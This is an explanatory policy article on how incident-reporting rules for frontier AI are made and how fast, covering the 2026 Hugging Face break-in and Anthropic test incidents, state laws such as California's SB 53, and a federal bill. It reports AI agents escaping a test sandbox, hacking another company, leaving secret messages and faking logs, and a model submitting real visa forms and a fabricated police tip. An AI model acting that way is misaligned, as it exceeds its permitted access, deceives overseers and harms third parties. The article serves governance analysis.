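# How binding rules for frontier AI incidents are made, and how quickly

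## What is a frontier AI incident, and what makes a rule about one binding?

A frontier AI incident is an event in which one of the most capable AI models causes serious harm or comes close to causing it. Laws usually apply to frontier developers, the companies that train such models, and identify them by the computing power they use in training and, for heavier duties, also by revenue. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an incident as of July 2025. They used a broad definition of their own that covers any event that caused real-world harm or could have done so.

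Rules about incidents range from a company's public promise to a supreme court judgment. A rule is binding if an authority or a court can impose a legal consequence for breaking it. Some of what governments and companies announced after the incidents of 2026 is worded like a rule but carries no such consequence.

### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by operating computers on its own. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards used in its public products, according to its first statement (OpenAI, 2026). The agents were not supposed to have open internet access, but they found a way to get it and searched for solutions to their test problems. They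 got into Hugging Face's production systems and reached internal data and credentials. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, after reporting the attack to law enforcement but before it knew whose model was behind it. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert three days after the disclosure. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face roughly ten days after the intrusion.

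The other case concerns Anthropic, which tests its Claude models on both practice and live websites. One model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department received 20 incomplete visa applications in all and processed none of them.

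A different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was working through randomly selected websites when it reached a page that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. It submitted a made-up tip about someone "matching the description" near the scene, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator read it. Anthropic found most of these events through a review of test transcripts that it began in July, according to the company's report as quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026).

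| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | By Hugging Face, in the days before 16 July; by OpenAI, 19 July, with the link to Hugging Face made on 20 July | By 21 July | By Hugging Face, 16 July; by OpenAI, 21 July |
| Visa applications | 19 in August, one in May | Late September 2026 | 8 October | 9 October |
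| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

The detection dates are based largely on the companies' own statements. The year of the August visa forms is also uncertain. PJ Media gives it as 2025, but *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) gives only the month.

### Why the definition matters

Any duty to report needs a starting point for its deadline, and Hoefer counts at least three different clocks in the police-tip episode. The model sent the tip 81 days before Anthropic told the police, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72 of those days. A deadline that ran from discovery would have covered only the last nine days, but the police complained about the delay in both "detecting and reporting", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.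 To shorten the 72 days before discovery, a rule would have to require monitoring as well as notice.

It can also be unclear when an incident has been discovered. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission a month earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). No one outside the company was yet known to have been harmed. These events were arguably already incidents under Wei and Heim's definition because they were near misses, meaning that they could have caused harm but did not. A rule that covered only actual harm would not have required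 OpenAI to report anything until July.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, recommends making near misses reportable by law. The June alert supports that recommendation only in part. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication, and people cannot report a near miss they do not recognise. Wei and Heim add that, in older industries, few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability well, because people are less willing to report their own errors when they might be fined. A broad definition of an incident is easier to defend when a report does not lead directly to a penalty.

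People can classify the same event differently even after it is over. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact". The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a body that President Trump had just set up to coordinate AI policy, described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both descriptions fit the visa forms. The event looks like a near miss because the department processed no application, but a false document did reach a live government system, and one could call that the harm.

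Whether a rule applies can also depend on the stage at which the event happens. Product law mostly covers things that a company has put on the market, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never going to be put on the market. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) concludes that a US company which discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it, unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a sector-specific rule that requires disclosure. GovAI wants the duty to cover training, evaluation and internal use. The 2026 cases support GovAI's position, because all of them took place during tests and affected somebody outside the company. Some authorities did act despite the lack of a reporting duty. In August, Alabama's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a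 legally binding demand for evidence, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents.

The hardest distinction to draw is between misuse by a person and action that no person instructed. Misuse is more familiar, and the law has a human wrongdoer to pursue. In a September threat report, for example, Anthropic (2026) described groups that had abused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The Hugging Face incident had no such wrongdoer, and observers disagreed about what that implied. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute said, "The AI itself was the attacker." Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted by Common Dreams, objected to the word "rogue" because the models were pursuing a task that OpenAI had set them, with access that OpenAI had given them.

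The two largely agree on the facts. OpenAI told its agents to solve hacking problems but did not tell them to hack Hugging Face. They disagree about what to emphasize, which matters a good deal in law. Under a definition that depends on instruction, the break-in counts as an autonomous act. If the test is whether the developer took reasonable care, Khlaaf's reading makes OpenAI's position worse, because it treats the break-in as a foreseeable result of the task, tools and rewards. US federal guidance of October 2026 took the first approach, defining a "control incident" by significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and against its operator's limits.

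Older statutes fit such events badly. Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give police a false report, but Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out that the offence applies to "a person". A prosecutor would have to show that someone at Anthropic knew the report was false, but according to the published account, nobody there knew of the tip until September. The company had told the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not expressly barred it from submitting forms.

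### The ladder of legal force

Rules about incidents differ in whom they bind and in the consequences of breaking them. The weakest is the voluntary promise. In the autumn of 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a declaration at the White House. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* cites it as typical of an administration that had relied on self-regulation. Such a promise commits only those who sign it, and the usual consequence of breaking it is embarrassment. The one indirect route to a penalty is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which can pursue deceptive practices. Merken and Scarcella note that inaccurate claims about safeguards could qualify.

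Guidance is an official body's statement of how it reads the law or what it recommends. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The practices are meant for every developer of such systems but are not binding, so a company that ignores them commits no offence.

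A code of practice falls between a binding rule and a voluntary commitment, because a statute can give it legal effect. Any developer can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, while other companies must show this by other means. Any fine is for breaching the Act, so a company that leaves the code loses an easier way to prove compliance.

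An emergency order takes effect at once, but binds only the party it names. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on 12 June 2026 it had cut access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. The order required nothing of other developers. The Commerce Department's letter invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the Miami Herald. Violations of that Act carry civil and criminal penalties. The government cited national security rather than a past incident, but it could use the same kind of order after one.

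Delegated rules are more general. A legislature gives an agency power to fill in the details, and the agency's rules apply to everyone in the class they cover. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The SEC can bring enforcement proceedings against a company that fails to do so. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July 2026, so this rule did not apply to either company.

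A statute binds everyone it covers, on the legislature's own authority. California's frontier AI law imposes its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The SEC and the Commerce Department, the agencies in the two preceding examples, also get their powers from statutes, and a court can set aside an order or rule that exceeds what Congress has authorized.

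Courts make rules as a by-product of deciding disputes between particular parties. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that a car maker owed a duty of care to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer. Buick had to pay only that driver, but lower courts in New York had to follow the reasoning in later cases, so any manufacturer that sold there could have to pay damages on the same ground. A judge who disregards a precedent can expect a higher court to reverse the decision.

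In October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosures, the Super Intelligence Force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents" and that doing so was "not optional". This statement is hard to place on the ladder. Aydogan's headline calls it a mandate, but both Aydogan and TVN24 report that it specified no penalty and no means of enforcement. Under the definition above, it was therefore not a binding rule when the Force issued it. Companies may still comply, since the government that made the demand had shown in June that it could restrict a developer's models by letter.

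### Binding and authoritative

A rule can bind people before they know what it means. It becomes authoritative, as used here, once its meaning is settled enough for developers, regulators and courts to read it the same way. The meaning of the SEC's disclosure rule was partly settled from the start because the rule depends on the word "material", which the US Supreme Court had already defined for securities law in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Lawyers share this test, though they still argue over how it applies to particular cases.

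The newer AI laws have no such history to draw on. GovAI records that California officials thought the Hugging Face incident fell below their state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the same event. These responses can be consistent, because the two laws have different terms. But an official's reading of a statute is not final, and until a court rules or a steady practice forms, a developer with a similar incident has to guess how far it can rely on that reading. Conversely, an industry may follow a piece of guidance so uniformly that everyone treats it as the answer. Such guidance is influential but not authoritative in this sense, because a company that departs from it faces no legal consequence.

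Four intervals measure how long a rule takes to get from an incident to a settled meaning:

- Event to proposal runs from the incident to the day on which a legislator introduces a bill or an agency publishes a draft.
- Proposal to adoption ends when the body with the power to make the rule has finally approved it.
- Adoption to application ends on the day from which a breach can have legal consequences, often months after approval so that companies can prepare.
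- Application to settled meaning ends when those who must obey the rule and those who enforce it share one reading, whether through a final judgment, consistent enforcement or a clarifying amendment.

The count of days starts on the day of the event, so the delay includes any time when nobody outside the company knew about it. In the case of the police tip, 83 days passed before a legislator could have read about it. If a rule doesn't respond to a particular event, the count starts when the rule is proposed. For a court case, filing the lawsuit counts as the proposal and the judgment counts as the adoption.

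One interval can be short while another is long. The proposal, adoption and application of the June order to Anthropic came almost at once, but that did not settle how far the 2018 Act reaches. A statute may take years to pass and then need little interpretation, if its drafters used terms that courts had already explained. The end of the last interval is also the hardest to date, because adoption and application leave an official record, while agreement on meaning usually becomes visible only afterwards, when companies and regulators have stopped disputing it.

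## Which incident laws have US legislatures passed, and how long did they take?

By December 2026, three US states had passed laws that require frontier developers to report incidents, and Congress had passed none. California passed the first, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act). Lawmakers in New York and Illinois worked from California's text, so the three laws share most of their wording.

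### What the three laws require

Each law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and each makes them report any "critical safety incident". In the California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the term covers four kinds of event:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), or alteration or theft of them, if it results in death or bodily injury.
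2. Harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materializes.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;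 or evading the control of its developer or user.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word. New York's definition is also identical, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The laws differ more in their deadlines, their fines and who receives the reports. The sponsors of New York's law claim in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that it gives wider access to incident reports than California's.

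| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident definition | Four categories above | Same | Same |
| Who must report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
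| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; anonymized yearly summary from January 2027 | Wider access than in California, according to the sponsors | Exempt from freedom of information law; anonymized yearly summary from January 2029 |
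| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Introduced | 7 January 2025 | 5 March 2025 | 3 February 2026, as an earlier bill of the same name |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final text 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
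| Introduction to signature | 265 days | 289 days (387 to the final text) | 153 days |
| Signature to application | 94 days | 378 days (280 from the final text) | 179 days |

When a reporting deadline starts to run may matter as much as how long it is. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so a company in California could argue that it has discovered an incident only once its investigation confirms one. National Law Review warns that a developer in New York should not assume it can wait for the investigation to finish. Infobae notes that the 24-hour warning to the police or another authority does not replace the 72-hour report to the state.

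The report can be very short. California and Illinois require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" describing it. The reporting form must also record whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Officials in both states may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the public sees only a yearly summary. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, outsiders have no official count of any reports the state has received.

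Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clauses in California and Illinois apply only to large developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold. National Law Review describes New York's penalties the same way. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and concealed an incident would therefore break the law without risking a fine under it. The reporting duty is not a binding rule for that company unless another statute supplies a penalty.

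### From bill to law

SB 53 had fairly broad support. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May 2025, and the Assembly amended it four times between July and September. The final votes were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill six days after receiving it.

The 265 days don't include an earlier attempt, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill, also by Senator Scott Wiener, was broader and would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Newsom signed SB 53 about a year after the veto. One former OpenAI employee told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that by their estimate SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

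New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It would have required developers to report "safety incidents", which could include alarming behaviour by models, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Fines could have reached $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul responded by proposing to replace almost all of the text with California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

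Hochul and the legislature then used a chapter amendment, a New York procedure in which the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce a second one containing the agreed changes. Lawmakers introduced the second bill the day before their 2026 session opened, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, which added 98 days to the process. The amended law keeps some of New York's own provisions but uses California's definition of an incident.

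Illinois was the quickest. BillTrack50 (2026) lists a bill with the same title as SB 315, introduced on 3 February 2026. Lawmakers later put their text into SB 315 through an amendment that replaced everything after the bill's opening formula, so SB 315's own introduction date is a poor measure of how long the AI law took. The legislature finished its work on the bill on 29 May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to Springfield Business Journal, he complained at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation.

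Having a ready-made text probably helped Illinois pass its law faster, though three laws are too few to rule out differences in legislative calendars as the cause. The reporting duty did not take effect much sooner than in California, however. Illinois took 332 days from introduction to application, and California took 359. New York took 667, mostly because its law does not apply until more than a year after Hochul first signed it.

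These figures don't measure how quickly a legislature reacts to an incident. All three governors signed before the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July 2026, though Pritzker signed only five days before it.

### Why the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold

SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force that July. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither of them, as quoted, went through the definition clause by clause.

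The first three categories are easy to apply. The first and third require death or bodily injury, and nobody was physically hurt. The second comes closer, because agents that break out of a test and hack another company are evading their developer's control and carrying out a cyberattack, but it also requires harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI describe the monetary harm as limited.

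The case for reporting depends on the fourth category, because that category does not require harm. OpenAI had to report only if the incident met all three of the category's elements.

The first element is deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether this had happened, because the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their task, and nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. In late August, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faked logs are much stronger evidence of deception than an escape from a test environment. Snow gave his view about two weeks before METR's report.

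The second element excludes deception of the developer only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test measured hacking skill, so Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better.

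The remaining requirement is that the behaviour demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, since stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties. The officials probably based their conclusion on this element. There is also an argument that the behaviour qualifies. The clause concerns the risk that an event reveals, so the small amount of damage does not settle the question. The statute also requires courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes, and its findings describe reporting as a way for government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. Hundreds of agents that jointly attack a company without being told to, and falsify logs as they do so, could fit that description. But the statute does not specify what the risk must have increased from, or by how much.

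Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the text allows other readings. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and a court would then decide what the clause means. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack, though Mission Local does not say that the investigation concerns the duty to report.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their wording would not change the result. An official there could weigh the fourth category differently, but would have to apply the same three elements. Their shorter deadlines would also have made little difference. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, before either a 72-hour deadline (23 July) or California's (4 August) would have expired.

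The deadlines would have mattered more if the definition had covered OpenAI's internal alert of 27 June. The 72-hour deadline would then have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in, and California's 15-day deadline on 12 July, while the attack was under way.

Other 2026 incidents are easier to classify. Anthropic's false police tip and visa applications injured nobody, and any deception was aimed at government offices, not at Anthropic. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed breakouts from test environments that summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these events triggered California's law.

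### Criticisms, and the case for a narrow law

GovAI's September brief blames the reporting rules themselves. Its author, Zaheed Kara, points out that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Besides covering near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, he recommends that lawmakers:

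- require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to trace an agent to the company running it
- specify which data developers must preserve
- test "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face case strongly supports the first of these. METR and another group, Redwood Research, could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour as early as May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. Better tracing would also have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker sooner.

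Arnold and Llerena would change the trigger more thoroughly. They would require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about AI risk. An event might qualify because it was unexpected, revealed advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or exposed a failure of safety measures. They object that under SB 53, nobody can tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk without the information that the report is supposed to supply. They would also give agencies power to investigate and to adjust the definition by rule.

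There is a serious case for a narrow law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench policies that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose it, and giving officials ways to verify their claims. The resulting evidence can then inform stricter rules. The report's co-authors are close to their subject. One has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

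Narrow duties are also less burdensome. California State Assembly staff noted that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose about catastrophic risk. An emergency agency with few AI specialists might struggle to use many minor reports, and writing to regulators takes engineers away from containing the incident.

These are good reasons to keep each report short and the accompanying obligations light, but weaker reasons to set a high threshold. A law meant to gather evidence will gather very little if companies must report only catastrophes and one hard-to-prove kind of deception, and the state would hear about a disaster with 50 deaths anyway. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that the law can reasonably cover more kinds of event if each report demands less. To limit the burden, they suggest that a company could send a simple notice during the emergency and a full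 account later. Singer and colleagues do not defend the present threshold either. They expect SB 53 to be a first step, and say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, has also called for a stronger law. In August it proposed that California require stricter cybersecurity throughout development and make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, objected that such duties could form a regulatory "moat" around established firms, because newer companies would struggle to pay for the staff and technology, but he said the protections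 might still be necessary. The legislature could limit this problem by using SB 53's revenue threshold to impose monitoring only on large developers.

Changing the definition of a critical safety incident will probably take another statute. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review some definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

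### The federal bills

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would set a much lower trigger. The text is dated 23 June 2026, 18 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. It would require a developer to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that "reportable activity" has occurred. The Secretary would have to set a faster schedule for anything that poses an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

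Activity can be reportable even if it injures no one. Reportable activity includes a model's attempts to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorized access to systems. It also includes attempted theft of model weights that had a credible prospect of success. Even if no event has occurred, a developer would have to report that a model could materially help someone attack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon, if the risk to national security or public safety is serious enough.

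The bill requires developers to report a near miss only if a serious incident was reasonably likely and was avoided solely because of something unrelated to their safeguards, such as a third party's intervention. Incidents stopped by a developer's own controls are excluded. This makes the clause narrower than GovAI's proposal and loses some useful information, because a safeguard that barely held can be as informative as one that failed. But it spares developers from reporting every time their controls worked.

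If the Secretary had designated the models involved, Moran's bill would very likely have required a report of the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents gained unauthorized access to another company's systems. The bill exempts behaviour elicited solely by an evaluation designed to elicit it, unless the behaviour also indicates what the model would do in ordinary use. But OpenAI had not designed its test to produce an attack on a real company. The alert of 27 June might also have qualified, in which case the report would have been due by 4 July, a week before the attack.

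In exchange for this wider duty, Moran's bill offers companies more protection than the state laws. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local authority could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for responding to a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty, and a company would remain liable for anything others could prove from independent evidence. This resembles the safe harbor that GovAI wants to test. The risk is that an agency that first learned of a failure from a report would have to find a second source before it could act. The penalty for failing to report would be up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted as a separate offence.

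The Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders and committee heads about a report of imminent or ongoing danger within 48 hours of receiving it, and about other reports within 30 days. None of the three state laws sets a deadline for officials to pass a report on.

If Congress passed Moran's bill, nobody would have to report until the Secretary decided by regulation which models and developers it covers. The Secretary would have up to 180 days to do this.

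The bill will lapse if it is not enacted by 3 January 2027, when the Congress elected on 3 November 2026 convenes. Moran or another member would then have to reintroduce it, and it would go back to committee under chairs chosen by the new majority. The same applies to the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), another House bill, which was reportedly being rewritten. A company's draft, such as Anthropic's, does not enter this process until a member of Congress introduces it.

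If Congress passed Moran's bill in the last days of the old session, the 180 days could run until early July 2027. If a member reintroduced it on 3 January and it moved as fast as SB 53 did, the president would sign it in late September 2027, and the duty to report might not apply until March 2028.

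## How do agencies turn a statute into detailed rules?

Moran's bill would bind nobody until the Secretary of Commerce decided which developers it covers. Legislatures often delegate decisions like this to an agency, which writes the detailed rules.

### Why legislatures delegate

Legislatures leave details to agencies partly because technical details go out of date. The three state laws fix their computing threshold in statute. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the laws won't cover those models until legislatures amend them. An agency with power over the threshold could change it without a new bill. Agencies also employ specialists and can spend months on a question that a legislative committee may have only an afternoon to consider. Sometimes the reason is political. Legislators who agree that companies should report serious incidents, but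 disagree on what "serious" means, can pass the reporting requirement and let an agency define the term.

An agency can decide only what the statute authorizes it to decide. That may be just the layout of a form, or it may extend to who must report and what counts as an incident. A rule within those limits binds companies much as the statute does. The exact wording of the authorization has mattered more in federal law since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. But if Congress has expressly authorized an agency to define a term, courts still leave the agency room to choose the definition.

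### Notice and comment, step by step

Most US agencies make binding rules through notice and comment, in which they publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and publish a final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic requirements for federal agencies, and presidents have added further reviews.

1. **Drafting.** The agency works out what the statute allows, estimates costs and benefits, and may ask the public for information before it proposes anything. No general deadline applies, though a particular statute may set one. This step can take anything from a few months to several years.
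2. **White House review.** An office within the president's budget office checks significant rules before publication. It has up to 90 days, and can extend the review.
3. **Proposal.** The agency publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The notice must identify the agency's legal authority and give the text or substance of the rule. Publication usually follows within days or weeks of clearance.
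4. **Comment.** Anyone can respond in writing. The Act sets no minimum period, but agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days and often extend the time for complicated rules.
5. **Revision.** The agency must consider the comments and explain the final rule, and courts expect it to answer the significant objections. If it changes the rule in a way that commenters could not have foreseen, it may have to publish a new proposal. This step has no general deadline either, and in the cases described below it took more than a year.
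6. **Second White House review.** The office can take up to 90 days again.
7. **Final publication.** A rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is a "major" rule with large economic effects. Agencies often give companies longer to prepare.

Two full White House reviews and a 60-day comment period add up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and read the comments. Moran's bill would give the Secretary 180 days. The reviews can finish early, and an agency with good cause can issue an interim rule before taking comments. Even so, the March 2028 date given above for the bill's reporting duty assumes that the Secretary would meet a very tight deadline.

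States have similar procedures. California agencies must allow at least 45 days for comment, and a separate state office then has 30 working days to check the rule's legality. New York agencies must usually allow at least 60 days for comment, and another 45 if they substantially revise the rule.

The New York State Department of Financial Services, which houses the state's new AI office, was writing rules in 2021 on what lenders must disclose to small businesses. In a letter filed with Maryland's legislature, the department explained that it posted a draft on its website on 21 September, before the formal procedure began, and edited it in response to comments. The formal proposal followed on 20 October, with comments open until 20 December.

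The department then revised the rule and took comments again. One change concerned when a lender has to state an annual percentage rate, as the law firm Chapman and Cutler (2023) explained to clients. In its published assessment of the comments, the department clarified that lenders could choose how to describe brokers' fees as long as they did so accurately and in writing. It adopted the final rule on 1 February 2023, 469 days after the formal proposal, and gave lenders six more months to comply.

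### How much the frontier AI laws delegate

| Question | California | New York | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules? | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Secretary of Commerce |
| Who must report? | Fixed by statute | Fixed by statute | Secretary decides by regulation |
| What must they report? | Fixed by statute | Fixed by statute, but DIGIT may add reporting requirements | Listed in the bill, but the Secretary may add to the list |
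| How soon? | 15 days, fixed by statute | 72 hours, fixed by statute | 7 days at most; Secretary may shorten |
| Can a federal standard take the place of the state's? | Yes, by regulation | Yes, by regulation | Not applicable |

California delegates the least. The Office of Emergency Services has to set up a way to file reports, but the statute lists the fields the form must include. The section on incident reporting, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the office make regulations only to designate federal standards that can stand in for the state's own.

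California cannot update SB 53's definitions by regulation. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the legislature removed that power to meet opponents' objections and substituted a yearly review by the Department of Technology. The department can only recommend that the legislature make changes, and its review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

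According to the same analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, again to meet objections. They therefore chose deliberately to require death or injury, and an agency that interpreted the law as not requiring either would probably lose in court. The Office of Emergency Services also could not make its view of the Hugging Face case binding by publishing it as a guideline, because California law forbids agencies to enforce general guidelines that they have not adopted as regulations.

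New York's office, DIGIT, has much more discretion. Section 1429 of the state's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026) allows it to adopt whatever regulations it needs to implement the law. It may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as requirements covering information from after a critical safety incident and plans for sharing information.

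DIGIT could use this power in at least two ways. It could explain existing terms, for example by listing the evidence that would show "materially increased catastrophic risk", the element that made the Hugging Face case so hard to classify. Or it could leave the definition alone and ask for additional reports on lesser events, including near misses. The text seems to permit the second option, since its list of examples is open-ended. A developer could reply that "consider" is a strange word to use when granting a power to impose duties, and that the legislature had dropped a broader definition of incidents only months before.

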